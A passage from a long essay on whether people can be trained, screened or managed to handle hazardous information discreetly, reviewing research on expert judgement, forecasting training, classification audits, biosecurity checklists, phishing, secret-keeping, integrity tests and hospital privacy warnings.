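Some of the disagreement should be easy to remove. Experts gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 1.8 and students gave it 3.5, possibly because they differed on whether making illegal drugs counts as a dual-use danger. The instructions could settle that in one sentence. Journals have a similar problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought publishers and editors together in September 2025, and its report, *Governance of dual-use research*, lists differing definitions among the problems they discussed and calls for more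 consistent assessment across journals.

Reviewers also differ in what they know. The experts expected less harm from the projects than the students did, and perhaps less benefit. This may be because the experts had watched more promising ideas fail. A course could tell students how often projects of a given kind succeed, or roughly how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. Students also recommended 3.6 precautions per project, against the experts' 2.4, and may not have realised how much delay some of these would cause. A course could explain that too.

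Facts will not settle every dispute, because people also differ in how much risk they will accept. Two reviewers might agree that a project has a one in 10,000 chance of helping a terrorist and still disagree about whether it should go ahead. Somebody with authority has to choose a standard. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer suggest learning from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which starts from a level of risk so low that virtually everyone would accept it, then requires whatever safeguards it takes to get below that level. They admit that misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident.

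A course could teach reviewers a common standard. This would bring their thresholds closer together, so they would treat similar projects more consistently. But it would not make them better at telling a dangerous project from a harmless one.

### When experience makes someone an expert

Years of reviewing did not bring the experts closer together. A plausible explanation is that expertise in making decisions develops only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein (2009) worked out this explanation together in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also describe a consensus that such expertise depends on certain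 conditions.

According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop reliable intuitions only where the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, including some that medical textbooks and journals had not yet described, then built a course for new nurses around these signs. A teacher of discretion would also like to find people who judge information hazards well and work out what they notice.

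Those nurses soon learned whether a baby really was ill. But if the virologist from the conference dinner publishes her result in full, most likely nobody will misuse it, even if publishing was reckless. If somebody does, it may happen ten years later and in secret, and investigators may never find out which paper helped. If she withholds the result, again nothing happens, and she can credit her caution. A scientist could therefore be too reckless or too timid for a whole career and still believe that experience had proved her right.

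It seems reasonable to worry more about a virus that spreads easily than about one that does not, but too few cases are known to show which features of a published result best predict misuse.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. Something similar could happen with secrets. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression can show an adversary where to look. If the adversary then found a use for the information, the official who suppressed it would conclude that he was right to worry.

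A virologist may be an excellent judge of whether another laboratory could repeat her experiment from a brief description, because she finds out quickly whether her own experiments work. She gets no such feedback about who would want to misuse them. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who are skilled at one task often feel just as confident about a related task at which they have no skill. Their article lists intelligence analysts, who also have to guess at other people's hidden plans, among the occupations in which experienced professionals performed poorly.

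These conditions apply to intuitive judgements, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. Slow, explicit reasoning might still do better than guesswork where intuition fails, and research on forecasting suggests that people can learn to reason this way.

### Forecasting, where the answers arrive

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the most encouraging trials of training in judgement. Over two years, volunteers estimated the probability of 199 events in world politics, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office as Italian prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to different conditions, including a training module of about 45 minutes. The module taught people to ask how often similar events had happened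 before, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence.

The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open.

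| Forecasters | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In teams, year 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Working alone, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams, year 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Training cut the error by roughly a tenth, and the benefit lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months, during which participants could look at the module again. The gain is modest, but few 45-minute courses achieve as much. Trained forecasters became better at telling which events would happen, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Working in a team also helped. The researchers put the best 2% of forecasters from the first year into teams together, and their error averaged 0.19 in the second year.

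Everyone in the tournament could see their own scores, whether or not they had taken the training. The trial therefore shows that a short course can help people who also get feedback, but not that it would help people who never find out whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues think clear feedback contributed to the forecasters' good performance. The researchers also needed the outcomes to know that the course worked.

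They also needed many outcomes. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, in line with how often this had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone judging the course by that event would have concluded that it did harm. Someone who handles hazardous information may see at most one such event in a career.

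Parts of the problem could still become forecasting questions. The virologist could estimate the chance that another group will publish the same finding within a year, then check whether one did. This estimate matters because keeping a result secret achieves little if others are about to publish it. Practice on such questions would improve one of the estimates that go into her decision, though it would not teach her how likely a terrorist is to use the result.

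### Officials with a rulebook

Governments try to reduce the need for personal judgement by writing guides to what is secret and training officials to apply them. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) gives some idea of how well this works. Several agencies had reviewed documents already open to the public at the US National Archives and had at least 25,315 of them withdrawn, because they believed that the documents still contained secrets or that another agency needed to check them. Auditors examined 1,353 of these records and decided whether each still met the standard for secrecy.

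| Review | Records sampled | Clearly right to withdraw | Questionable | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, State Department records | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Air Force | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, internet collection | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

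William Leonard, who directed the office, was disappointed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* quotes him as saying that even trained classifiers with the latest guides "got it clearly right only 64% of the time".

The audit's results are a little unfair to the classifiers. All 134 of the emergency agency's decisions counted as wrong because the rules at the time banned agencies from making a properly released document secret again, whatever it contained. Excluding those decisions, 71% were clearly right and 15% clearly wrong. The CIA had also withdrawn some harmless records to disguise which ones it cared about, and the Air Force's guide had changed since its reviewers made some of their decisions. The auditors were not a perfect standard either. At the Kennedy Library they had all the guidance that the staff had used, but they never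 saw the CIA reviewers' handbook, which may explain some of the difference in the results.

Even so, the audit is evidence that training and a guide do not guarantee consistent decisions. Reviewers had withdrawn some records wrongly, and many of the records they were right to withdraw were public only because earlier officials had failed to recognise what was in them. Agencies were also more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when the supposed secret belonged to another agency, as one would expect if people judge well only the kind of information they work with. Because the auditors looked only at withdrawn records, nobody can tell from their figures how well the reviewers distinguished secret records from harmless ones.

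The auditors criticized even some decisions that were correct under the rules, because officials often asked whether they could keep a record secret and seldom whether they should. Some of the information was already available in government publications, and the auditors warned that withdrawing an old document might do harm by drawing attention to it. Many records were secret only because a CIA official's name appeared on a list of people who had received a copy about 50 years earlier. A reviewer can learn from a guide that such names are secret, but she still has to ask whether anyone could do harm with a particular name.

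Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) report a controlled experiment in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*. They gave 14 people who classify documents at a US nuclear weapons laboratory 24 short passages whose correct classification the researchers knew. Some passages came with a computer's suggestion. Correct suggestions made the classifiers better at telling secret passages from unclassified ones, and wrong suggestions made them worse. When a machine-learning program mislabeled a secret passage as unclassified and highlighted the terms it had relied on, the classifiers' accuracy on such passages fell by 25%. The same wrong answer without the highlighting had no clear effect.

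In a second experiment, seven classifiers read whole documents. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on secret documents, while wrong suggestions made no clear difference. Stites and colleagues did not test a course, and for security reasons they do not say how accurate the classifiers were without help. But they were able to measure discrimination directly because they had documents with known answers.

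### Making an answer key

A teacher of discretion could build a similar set for information hazards. She would collect short descriptions of results, some alarming and some harmless, ask a few dozen experts to rate them independently, and keep the cases on which nearly all of them agreed. Students would judge one case at a time and immediately learn what the experts had said and why. The teacher would then test them on new cases to see whether they had improved. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer recommend something close to this for research, which is to add projects of clearly high and clearly low risk to future studies as benchmarks.

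Students taught to agree with experts would also learn any mistakes the experts share. Kahneman and Klein accept a profession's opinion of who its experts are only where there is evidence that this opinion reflects real success. A colleague can see that one fire captain saves more buildings than another, but there is no comparable record for people who judge information hazards.

Practice on easy cases, where experts agree, would still be useful, because people who work with sensitive information presumably make many easy decisions and can get them wrong. Students might also learn to notice when a new case resembles none of the agreed ones. Kahneman and Klein regard recognising unusual cases as a mark of real expertise. Someone who can tell that a case is too hard for her can get a second opinion, so a course might reasonably aim to teach people to sort cases into dangerous, harmless and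 too hard to decide alone.

### Do checklists improve decisions?

The Netherlands Biosecurity Office made its online checklist, the *Dual-Use Quickscan*, for researchers who work with microorganisms. They answer its 15 questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown". Many concern concrete features of the work, such as whether it could change which species a microbe infects, help the microbe spread, or make it resistant to drugs. Each question comes with an explanation and published examples.

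If any answer is "yes" or "unknown", the researcher should talk to her institution's biorisk adviser. They can agree on precautions, and a committee can take over if they are still unsure. If every answer is "no", misuse is unlikely, though the developers say nobody can rule it out. They advise repeating the exercise when a project changes, produces an unexpected result or is about to be published.

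The virologist's project would not have passed. She was studying how an animal virus comes to infect human cells, so she would have answered "yes" to the question about species. A virologist can answer that question from what she already knows about viruses. But she would also have had to judge whether others are likely to be able to use her knowledge and technology for malicious purposes, which is the judgement she needed help with. The Quickscan also has no formal system of weights. More "yes" answers mean that a project is more likely to have dual-use potential, but one "yes" about reconstructing an extinct virus might matter more than several others.

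Nobody seems to have tested whether the Quickscan improves decisions. The developers had a committee of researchers, biosafety officers and other specialists check its content and wording, which is a sensible way to find missing topics and confusing questions. They report no comparison between people who used it and people who did not. They also cannot learn much from its use, because the website does not collect answers, for security reasons.

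The closest evidence is that the students didn't change their ratings after working through the US government's questions. That is mildly discouraging, but the students were rating other people's projects. The Quickscan is mainly meant to get researchers to think about their own projects and talk to an adviser, and it could do that without changing anyone's rating.

Research on simple formulas gives some reason for hope. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. Rules did well largely because they always give the same answer to the same facts, while people do not. However, the researchers in those studies knew how the cases had turned out and could check the rules against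 them. Without known outcomes, a checklist may make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate. Universities would then at least treat similar projects similarly, but they would all overlook any important danger the checklist left out.

A set of agreed cases would make a proper trial fairly cheap. Researchers could give the same projects to two randomly assigned groups and let only one use the Quickscan. Since one "yes" on the checklist is enough to send a project to an adviser, that group would probably flag more of the dangerous projects and more of the harmless ones. The trial would therefore have to count both correct flags and false alarms.

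## Holding back: how much depends on stable personal traits

Someone can notice that information is dangerous, judge the danger correctly, and still share the information. People often put this down to character, believing that only some people can keep a secret.

The claim that discretion is a stable trait is stronger than the claim that people differ in it. A clerk who let something slip last week differs from one who didn't, but perhaps only because he was having a bad day. A trait would have to show over the years and across situations, and an employer could hire for it only if a measure taken before hiring predicted later behaviour. No single study seems to show all of this for discretion, so most of the evidence comes from related behaviour, such as clicking on phishing links, telling friends' secrets and stealing from employers.

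### Do the same people keep failing?

The trial at UC San Diego Health, where training barely reduced clicks, also shows how failures were spread among the staff. Ho and colleagues' figures for each fake email imply that the average employee received about 7.5 of them and failed 12.7%. If everyone had the same 12.7% chance of failing each time, some people would still fail repeatedly and others never, by luck alone. About 64% (1 − 0.873^7.5) would fail at least once. The table compares the shares expected from luck with the actual shares.

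| Fake emails failed | Expected if all were equally prone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 56% |
| At least two | 24% | 26% |
| At least three | 6% | 10% |
| At least four | 1% | 3.5% |

More people never failed, and more failed repeatedly, than would be expected if everyone were equally likely to fail, so the staff did differ. The observed shares roughly match a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in individual failure rates, which would put most people between 5% and 21%.

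These differences are real, but most of the people who failed did not belong to a fixed careless group. Those who failed at least four times accounted for only about 15% of all failures. If the hospital had identified them at their job interviews and not hired them, most of the failures would still have happened. Hundreds of others avoided seven fake emails and then fell for the eighth.

People probably differ in carefulness even less than this spread suggests. Staff did not all receive the same mix of easy and hard lures, and people use email differently. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff opened only about 35% of the fake emails for which the software tracked opening. A nurse who rarely reads her email may look more careful than a colleague in human resources who opens attachments all day.

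The university's records cover almost four years, so they are better evidence of stability. Most people who clicked on one fake email did not click on the next, but 20% did, compared with 9% of people who had not clicked on the first. Hydari and colleagues calculate that stable differences between employees may explain 85–90% of this tendency to repeat under their lower estimate of how much a click itself affects later behaviour, but only about 40% under their higher estimate. They count a high-pressure job as a stable difference, so neither figure measures personality alone.

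Staff were much more consistent in reporting suspicious emails than in clicking on them. Those who had reported one reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. Clicking is usually a slip, whereas reporting is a deliberate act that can become a habit. Knowing how to report an email also helps. Discretion may be more consistent where it depends on a deliberate habit than where it depends on never being caught off guard.

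The best evidence that some people are persistently more prone to phishing comes from a study by Gordon and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues. Healthcare staff who were sent on a course after five or more failures kept failing more often than other staff. If their earlier failures had been bad luck alone, they should have done no worse than anyone else afterwards, with or without a course. But they presumably went back to the same jobs and inboxes, so the study doesn't show that their character was the cause.

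Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, looked for personal characteristics that distinguish "repeat clickers", people who repeatedly fall for phishing emails. At the university they studied, repeat clickers had a lower "need for cognition" (roughly, they enjoyed hard thinking less) and were more inclined to believe that what happened to them depended on their own actions. However, each participant received only four phishing emails, mixed with four harmless ones, so someone could click twice by bad luck. Repeat clickers also checked their email more often, which could explain some of their clicks regardless of personality.

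### Who passes on a secret

Clicking on a link is mostly a failure to notice, so we can learn more about holding back from what people do with information they know is secret.

In *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People's Secrets*, Salerno and Slepian (2022) asked participants about thousands of secrets they had learned in everyday life, from unhappiness at work to infidelity. Participants had revealed 30% of these secrets on average, according to ASU News (2022). The researchers expected a much lower figure for secrets that someone close had confided directly, but participants had revealed 26% of those. Either average could arise because a few people reveal nearly everything or because nearly everyone reveals a secret now and then, and only the first pattern would support the idea that discretion is a stable trait.

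Whether people keep a secret depends a good deal on its content. In one experiment, participants imagined that a friend had told them a secret and asked them not to tell anyone, so that the friend's spouse would not find out. When the secret was something the participant would consider morally wrong, 34% said they would tell at least one person, compared with 14% when it was not. Salerno and Slepian found the same pattern in real secrets. They argue that people reveal immoral secrets out of moral outrage, as a punishment. The participants were reporting or predicting their own behaviour, and some had probably revealed more than they admitted.

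Someone who never gossips might leak a document that disgusts him. Hiring people for their strict moral standards will not necessarily prevent this, and may even bring in more people who are easily outraged, though some of their leaks would be justified. Someone who thinks discretion is a stable trait could reply that moral values last for years, so anyone who knew a person's values could predict which secrets he would tell. That would still be a lasting difference between people, but not a general ability to keep secrets.

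There is more research on how people treat their own secrets. Boland, Slepian and Ward (2024), in *Who has secrets and who keeps them?*, asked participants which of 38 commonly hidden kinds of experience they had had, and which they were keeping secret. Among people with the same number of these experiences, extraverts kept fewer secret, while conscientious people and those high in neuroticism (the tendency towards negative emotions) kept more.

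These differences were reliable but small. In the largest of the personality studies, with 11,562 people, the average participant had about 14 kinds of secret. Someone at the top of the seven-point extraversion scale would have fewer kinds than an otherwise similar person at the bottom, but the difference would be less than two. An interviewer who turned down every talkative applicant would lose many good people for very little benefit.

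A person's handling of her own secrets is also not necessarily a good guide to how she handles an employer's. Boland and colleagues found that people who worry about how they appear to others keep more of their own experiences secret. At the conference dinner, the same worry could lead the virologist to reveal her laboratory's result to impress her neighbour. Hiring people whom others already trust with secrets would not help either. A review by Nguyen and Slepian finds that certain personality traits make someone more likely to be confided in. But a sympathetic listener may be a poor keeper of secrets.

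### Personality and security rules

Studies of whether people follow security rules are closer to the workplace. *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management*, a review, links impulsivity, risk-taking and a failure to think about future consequences to breaking security policies. Kennison and Chan-Tin (2020), in *Taking Risks With Cybersecurity*, found that personality and a willingness to take risks unrelated to technology helped to predict how safely people said they behaved online. Impulsivity is plausibly linked to indiscretion too, since someone who blurts out an answer has often not stopped to think.

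The main weakness of this research is that participants report both their own personality and their own behaviour. A participant who likes to think of herself as careful will tend to describe both as careful, even if she reuses one password everywhere, and such answers create a correlation between the two. *Susceptibility and resilience to cyber threat*, which compared participants' reports with their choices in a simulated task, warns that studies based only on self-reports may overestimate how well personality predicts behaviour.

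Personality may also affect how people respond to their circumstances. Johnston and colleagues (2016) analysed 317 observations of insiders' intentions to break security policy and found that two broad personality traits altered the link between how people saw their situation and what they intended to do. A threat of punishment might therefore deter one employee but not another. If so, a personality score would predict little unless the employer also knew the person's working conditions.

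### Tests taken before hiring

Employers have long used integrity tests to predict which applicants will steal or otherwise misbehave. Some tests ask openly about honesty and past misconduct, while others resemble personality questionnaires. Researchers judge a test by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and what they later do.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1993), in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, pooled 665 correlations and estimated that integrity tests correlated at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The tests also predicted theft, disciplinary problems and absence from work. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, a technical report on the same research, found that they predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than theft alone. This is a warning for anyone who wants to screen for discretion, because leaking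 secrets is at least as specific as theft. The report also warns that studies of existing employees may have made the tests look better than they would be with applicants.

Much of the early evidence came from companies that sold the tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Scores correlated with misconduct at work at 0.42 when employees admitted it, 0.15 when it came from the employer's records, and 0.11 when other people reported it.

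Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis covered only part of the available data. Harris, Jones and colleagues argued in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012) that it had confirmed a meaningful link with misconduct, and attributed its cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain had met their rules. They had wanted to know how well the tests predict what an individual does at work. Employers want to know the same thing, so the narrower collection seems more useful here even though it is smaller.

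The gap between 0.42, from questionnaires, and 0.15, from employers' records, matters more for discretion than the dispute over which studies to include. Someone who admits to petty theft on a test will probably admit to it on a later questionnaire too, so the higher figure partly reflects frankness. The lower figure is probably too low, because employers record only the misconduct that somebody noticed. The true correlation is probably somewhere between the two. For leaks it may be lower than that, since an honest person may still be unable to resist telling a good story.

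All these estimates also depend on statistical corrections. Employers see only how the people they hired behave, so researchers often adjust the correlation upwards to allow for the rejected applicants. Paul Sackett and colleagues later argued that the usual adjustments had made many selection methods look better than they are. Hudson Solutions and Master-HR both accept this criticism, although they sell assessments.

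### Screening for a rare failing

Even a test with some validity can do badly when the behaviour it should predict is rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply to an organisation and 100 of them (1%) would leak something serious if hired. The organisation tests everyone and rejects the 1,000 applicants with the worst scores. The table assumes that test scores and the tendency to leak both follow bell curves, and uses the two correlations from the research on misconduct.

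| Correlation between score and tendency to leak | Leakers rejected | Harmless applicants rejected | Leakers among the 9,000 who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | 19 | 981 | 0.9% |
| 0.42 | 43 | 957 | 0.6% |

With a correlation of 0.15, the organisation rejects more than 50 harmless people for every leaker it rejects, and 81 of the 100 leakers still pass. With a correlation of 0.42 it does much better, but over 95% of the people it rejects would never have leaked anything. This is mainly because there are 99 harmless applicants for every leaker, so rejecting even a small share of them means rejecting many more harmless people than leakers.

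Screening looks better when an employer has far more applicants than jobs. If the organisation had only 1,000 places and gave them to the people with the best scores, even a weak test, with a correlation of 0.15, would let in only four or five leakers, compared with ten if it chose people at random. But the organisation would then have filled every place by score on this one test, and could not also pick the best scientists. A laboratory that needs one of the few people in the world who can do a particular job has no spare applicants to reject.

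Security-clearance investigators review an applicant's questionnaire and look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and some agencies also use a polygraph. How well this vetting works is largely unknown. An agency can count the cleared people it has caught leaking, but not those it never caught, and it cannot know what rejected applicants would have done. Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning both had clearances, but their cases are weak evidence about the accuracy of vetting, because people without clearances seldom have classified files to leak. To measure accuracy, an agency would have to clear a random sample of the people it meant to reject and then watch them, and an agency is unlikely to agree to that.

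Researchers have studied the polygraph more than the rest of the screening process. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening federal employees. Background checks may do better because they turn up facts, such as large debts or a record of breaking security rules. People who expect the checks to continue may also be more careful. An agency that repeats the checks depends less on getting the first decision right.

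### Traits can change

A test at the job interview is also less useful if people change later. In 2017, Brent Roberts and colleagues reviewed 207 studies that had measured personality before and after an intervention, often psychotherapy. Over about 24 weeks on average, traits changed by 0.37 of a standard deviation, and the change persisted after treatment ended. So even if discretion is a trait, people may still be able to change it.

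The personality changes seen in therapy give employers limited hope, because weeks of therapy for people who want help are very different from an online course for people who want to get back to work. The trait that changed most was emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. In the research by Boland and colleagues, more neurotic people kept slightly more of their own secrets, so becoming calmer might make someone a little more open.

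Impulsivity would be a better target. *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management* describes exercises that train working memory (the ability to hold things in mind) and reduce impulsivity and risk-taking in the general population. It suggests using them to improve security behaviour. They would help people keep secrets only if people also became less impulsive outside the exercises, including when a friendly stranger asks about their work.

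People can also work around a trait without changing it. Someone who knows she talks too much after two glasses of wine can drink water at the conference dinner, or ask a colleague to sit next to her. An employer could teach these tactics fairly cheaply, though they would help only those who know their own weaknesses and want to keep quiet.

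## How rules, colleagues and monitoring change behaviour

A virologist at a conference dinner can ask a colleague to sit next to her to help her stay discreet, so that she doesn't rely on her character alone. Her laboratory can also help by setting a clear rule, which saves her from judging every question afresh and gives her a polite excuse, since few people take offence at "we don't discuss results before publication". The example of senior people may influence her more than the rule, especially if her own professor is discussing unpublished results at the same dinner.

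A researcher may hold back because she expects her employer to find out if she says too much. If she does say too much, a colleague can talk to her privately the next morning, while she still remembers the conversation. The laboratory can also limit how many people have anything to reveal, for example by not showing students a genetic sequence.

Dinner conversations leave no record, so these measures are hard to test there. Hospitals are a better place to test them, because their software logs who opens which patient's file.

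### A warning on the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre in the first seven months of 2018. Monitoring software flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the record of a patient they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, saying that it had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital delayed all discipline until the trial was over, then disciplined both groups.

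| | Warned that night | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Opened a record without permission again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further unauthorised accesses | 4 | 326 |
| To the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| To another patient's record | 0 | 13 |

The difference is 38 percentage points, far more than the 1.7 points in the San Diego phishing trial, even allowing for the fact that everyone here had already broken the rule once. The effect also seems to have lasted, since the control group had 56 further accesses more than 90 days after the first and the warned group had none.

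The paper describes its trial as nonrandomised, yet says the hospital selected the 219 employees at random, and doesn't explain how. Its description of the statistics includes an unrelated test comparing Medicaid costs at different kinds of hospital, presumably left over from other work. Nick Culbertson, one of the three researchers, was at Protenus, a company that sells software for detecting this kind of access, so he had an interest in the result. These are good reasons to want a second trial. However, the counts are simple, and the hospital would have had to choose the groups very unfairly to produce 2% and 40% if the email had no effect.

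A more important limitation is that the email mostly stopped employees from returning to records they had already opened. In the control group, 313 of the 326 further accesses were of this kind. Jiang and colleagues do not say who the patients were, but an employee who keeps returning to one record is probably following a particular person, such as a sick relative or a colleague.

Only 13 further accesses in the control group involved a different patient, compared with none in the warned group. Chance would almost never produce this difference if 13 different employees were responsible, but it easily could if two or three employees were responsible for all 13. The trial therefore does not show whether the email made anyone more careful with patients' records in general.

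The trial also counted only one kind of mistake. The hospital did not measure whether nurses who received such an email hesitated to open records they did need. The software also would not have detected a warned employee who stopped opening the record and asked the patient's doctor for news instead.

### Why the email worked

Some people may have learned a rule from the email. The hospital forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends, colleagues or other acquaintances without written authorisation. Someone checking her mother's test results might have thought this was allowed. If so, she was corrected just after her mistake, as embedded training is meant to do. But medical staff hear a lot about patient privacy, and it seems unlikely that 40% of them would have gone on looking simply because nobody had told them to stop.

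Fear of getting caught probably explains more. Staff in the control group had broken the same rule and, as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed. The warned staff knew that the hospital was watching and had identified them. The email apparently threatened no particular penalty, but most employees could guess that a second offence would get them into trouble. In the Swiss phishing trial, a warning email that did threaten a consequence also reduced repeated clicking.

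The email may also have made a norm visible. If everyone on a ward looks up neighbours and minor celebrities, a new nurse may conclude that the official rule is a formality. A message on the same night shows her that somebody at the hospital disapproves. It also makes the behaviour harder to excuse, because "I was only looking" is less convincing once she has been told that looking is a violation. *Rotten apples, bad barrels and sticky situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review for a British professional body for human resources, found that people behave much less ethically when they have a justification at hand, such as the belief that the act has no serious consequences.

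The trial can't separate these explanations, because one email did all of this at once. A hospital could separate them by sending different messages to different staff. Some could get a general reminder of the rule that doesn't reveal they were caught, and others could be told only that the software records every access.

An employer needs to know whether rules, colleagues or monitoring changed people's behaviour before copying the method. People who have learned a rule, or come to share a norm, might follow it anywhere. People who are afraid of the software will be careful only where it monitors them, which doesn't include a virologist's conversation with her neighbour at dinner.

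Deterrence also works only on someone who stops to think. An employee who types a patient's name into a search box has a few seconds to consider the risk, but someone who blurts out a secret does not. Kish-Gephart and colleagues (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, pooled over 30 years of research on unethical choices at work and unexpectedly found that several factors predicted people's behaviour better than they predicted people's intentions. If some unethical choices come from impulse rather than calculation, as they suggest, higher penalties would do little to prevent them.

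### Detection matters more than punishment

Most research on why staff obey information rules relies on asking them. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, surveyed 303 employees of a large Taiwanese medical centre. Staff who believed the hospital monitored its records were more likely to say they would follow the privacy policy (a coefficient of 0.41, where 0 would mean no link after allowing for the other factors). Believing that punishment was certain had a weaker link (0.36), and believing that it was severe had the weakest (0.16). The link with certainty was strongest among staff who thought there was little monitoring.

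This fits the hospital trial, in which staff changed their behaviour after learning that someone had noticed. But the survey can't clearly distinguish certainty from severity. People who rated one highly usually rated the other highly too (a correlation of 0.71), and one of the severity questions asked whether the hospital disciplines employees who break the rules, which is at least as much about certainty. The questionnaires were anonymous, but a coordinator in each department handed them out and collected them, so staff still had some reason to sound obedient.

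*Seeing the forest and the trees*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined 25 studies of compliance with security policies. The table gives some of the averages.

| What the employee reports | Average link with compliance |
|---|---|
| A favourable attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| A belief that other people expect compliance | 0.54 |
| Commitment by top managers | 0.47 |
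| Certainty of detection | 0.41 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

The order is plausible, and detection again ranks well above severe punishment. Colleagues and managers also seem to matter, though the figure for top managers seems to rest on only three results. However, Cram and colleagues note that the factors at the top are probably the hardest for an employer to influence, while managers can change rewards and penalties fairly easily. The first figure is also of little use to an employer, since people who approve of a policy can be expected to say they will follow it.

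The link with other people's expectations averaged 0.63 in studies of security policy in general, but only 0.20 in studies of particular rules, such as updating antivirus software. Perhaps employees sense that everyone is supposed to care about security but don't know what their colleagues think about any one rule. If the same is true of discretion, a laboratory that wants people to keep quiet about unpublished sequences should say so rather than rely on a general reputation for being careful.

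Syntheses of this research do not all agree about how much norms and punishment matter. *Reliable Behavioural Factors in the Information Security* classes both perceived norms and the certainty of sanctions as having a reliable but weak effect. However, a larger effect could also be classed as weak if the estimate is too uncertain to put it reliably above a threshold, so the syntheses contradict each other less than they seem to. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, describe the evidence on sanctions as mixed and argue that the results depend on context and research method.

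The main problem is the measures. Of the 25 studies that Cram and colleagues combined, 21 measured what people intended to do. Only five measured actual compliance, and even those counted statements such as "I comply with the policy" as compliance. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree?*, two of the same researchers, Cram and D'Arcy, later questioned whether compliance is the right thing to measure. They point out that policies vary in how clear and complete they are, that employees do not always know what their employer's policy contains, and that the link between compliance and an organisation's security is ambiguous. The difficulty is greater for discretion, because many of the important decisions fall outside any policy.

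### Departments with good and bad reputations

Research on scientific misconduct is another way to study norms. Researchers rate the "climate" of their department, including what colleagues value, how fairly supervisors treat people and how much pressure there is to cut corners, and then report on misconduct.

*Initial Results from the Survey of Organizational Research Climates (SOuRCe)* (Martinson, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 2013 study by Crain and colleagues of about 1,000 faculty members and postdocs at 40 leading American medical centres. More than 46% admitted to at least one of four neglectful research practices in the previous three years. For five of the seven aspects of workplace climate in the survey, people who gave worse ratings were more likely to admit to neglect.

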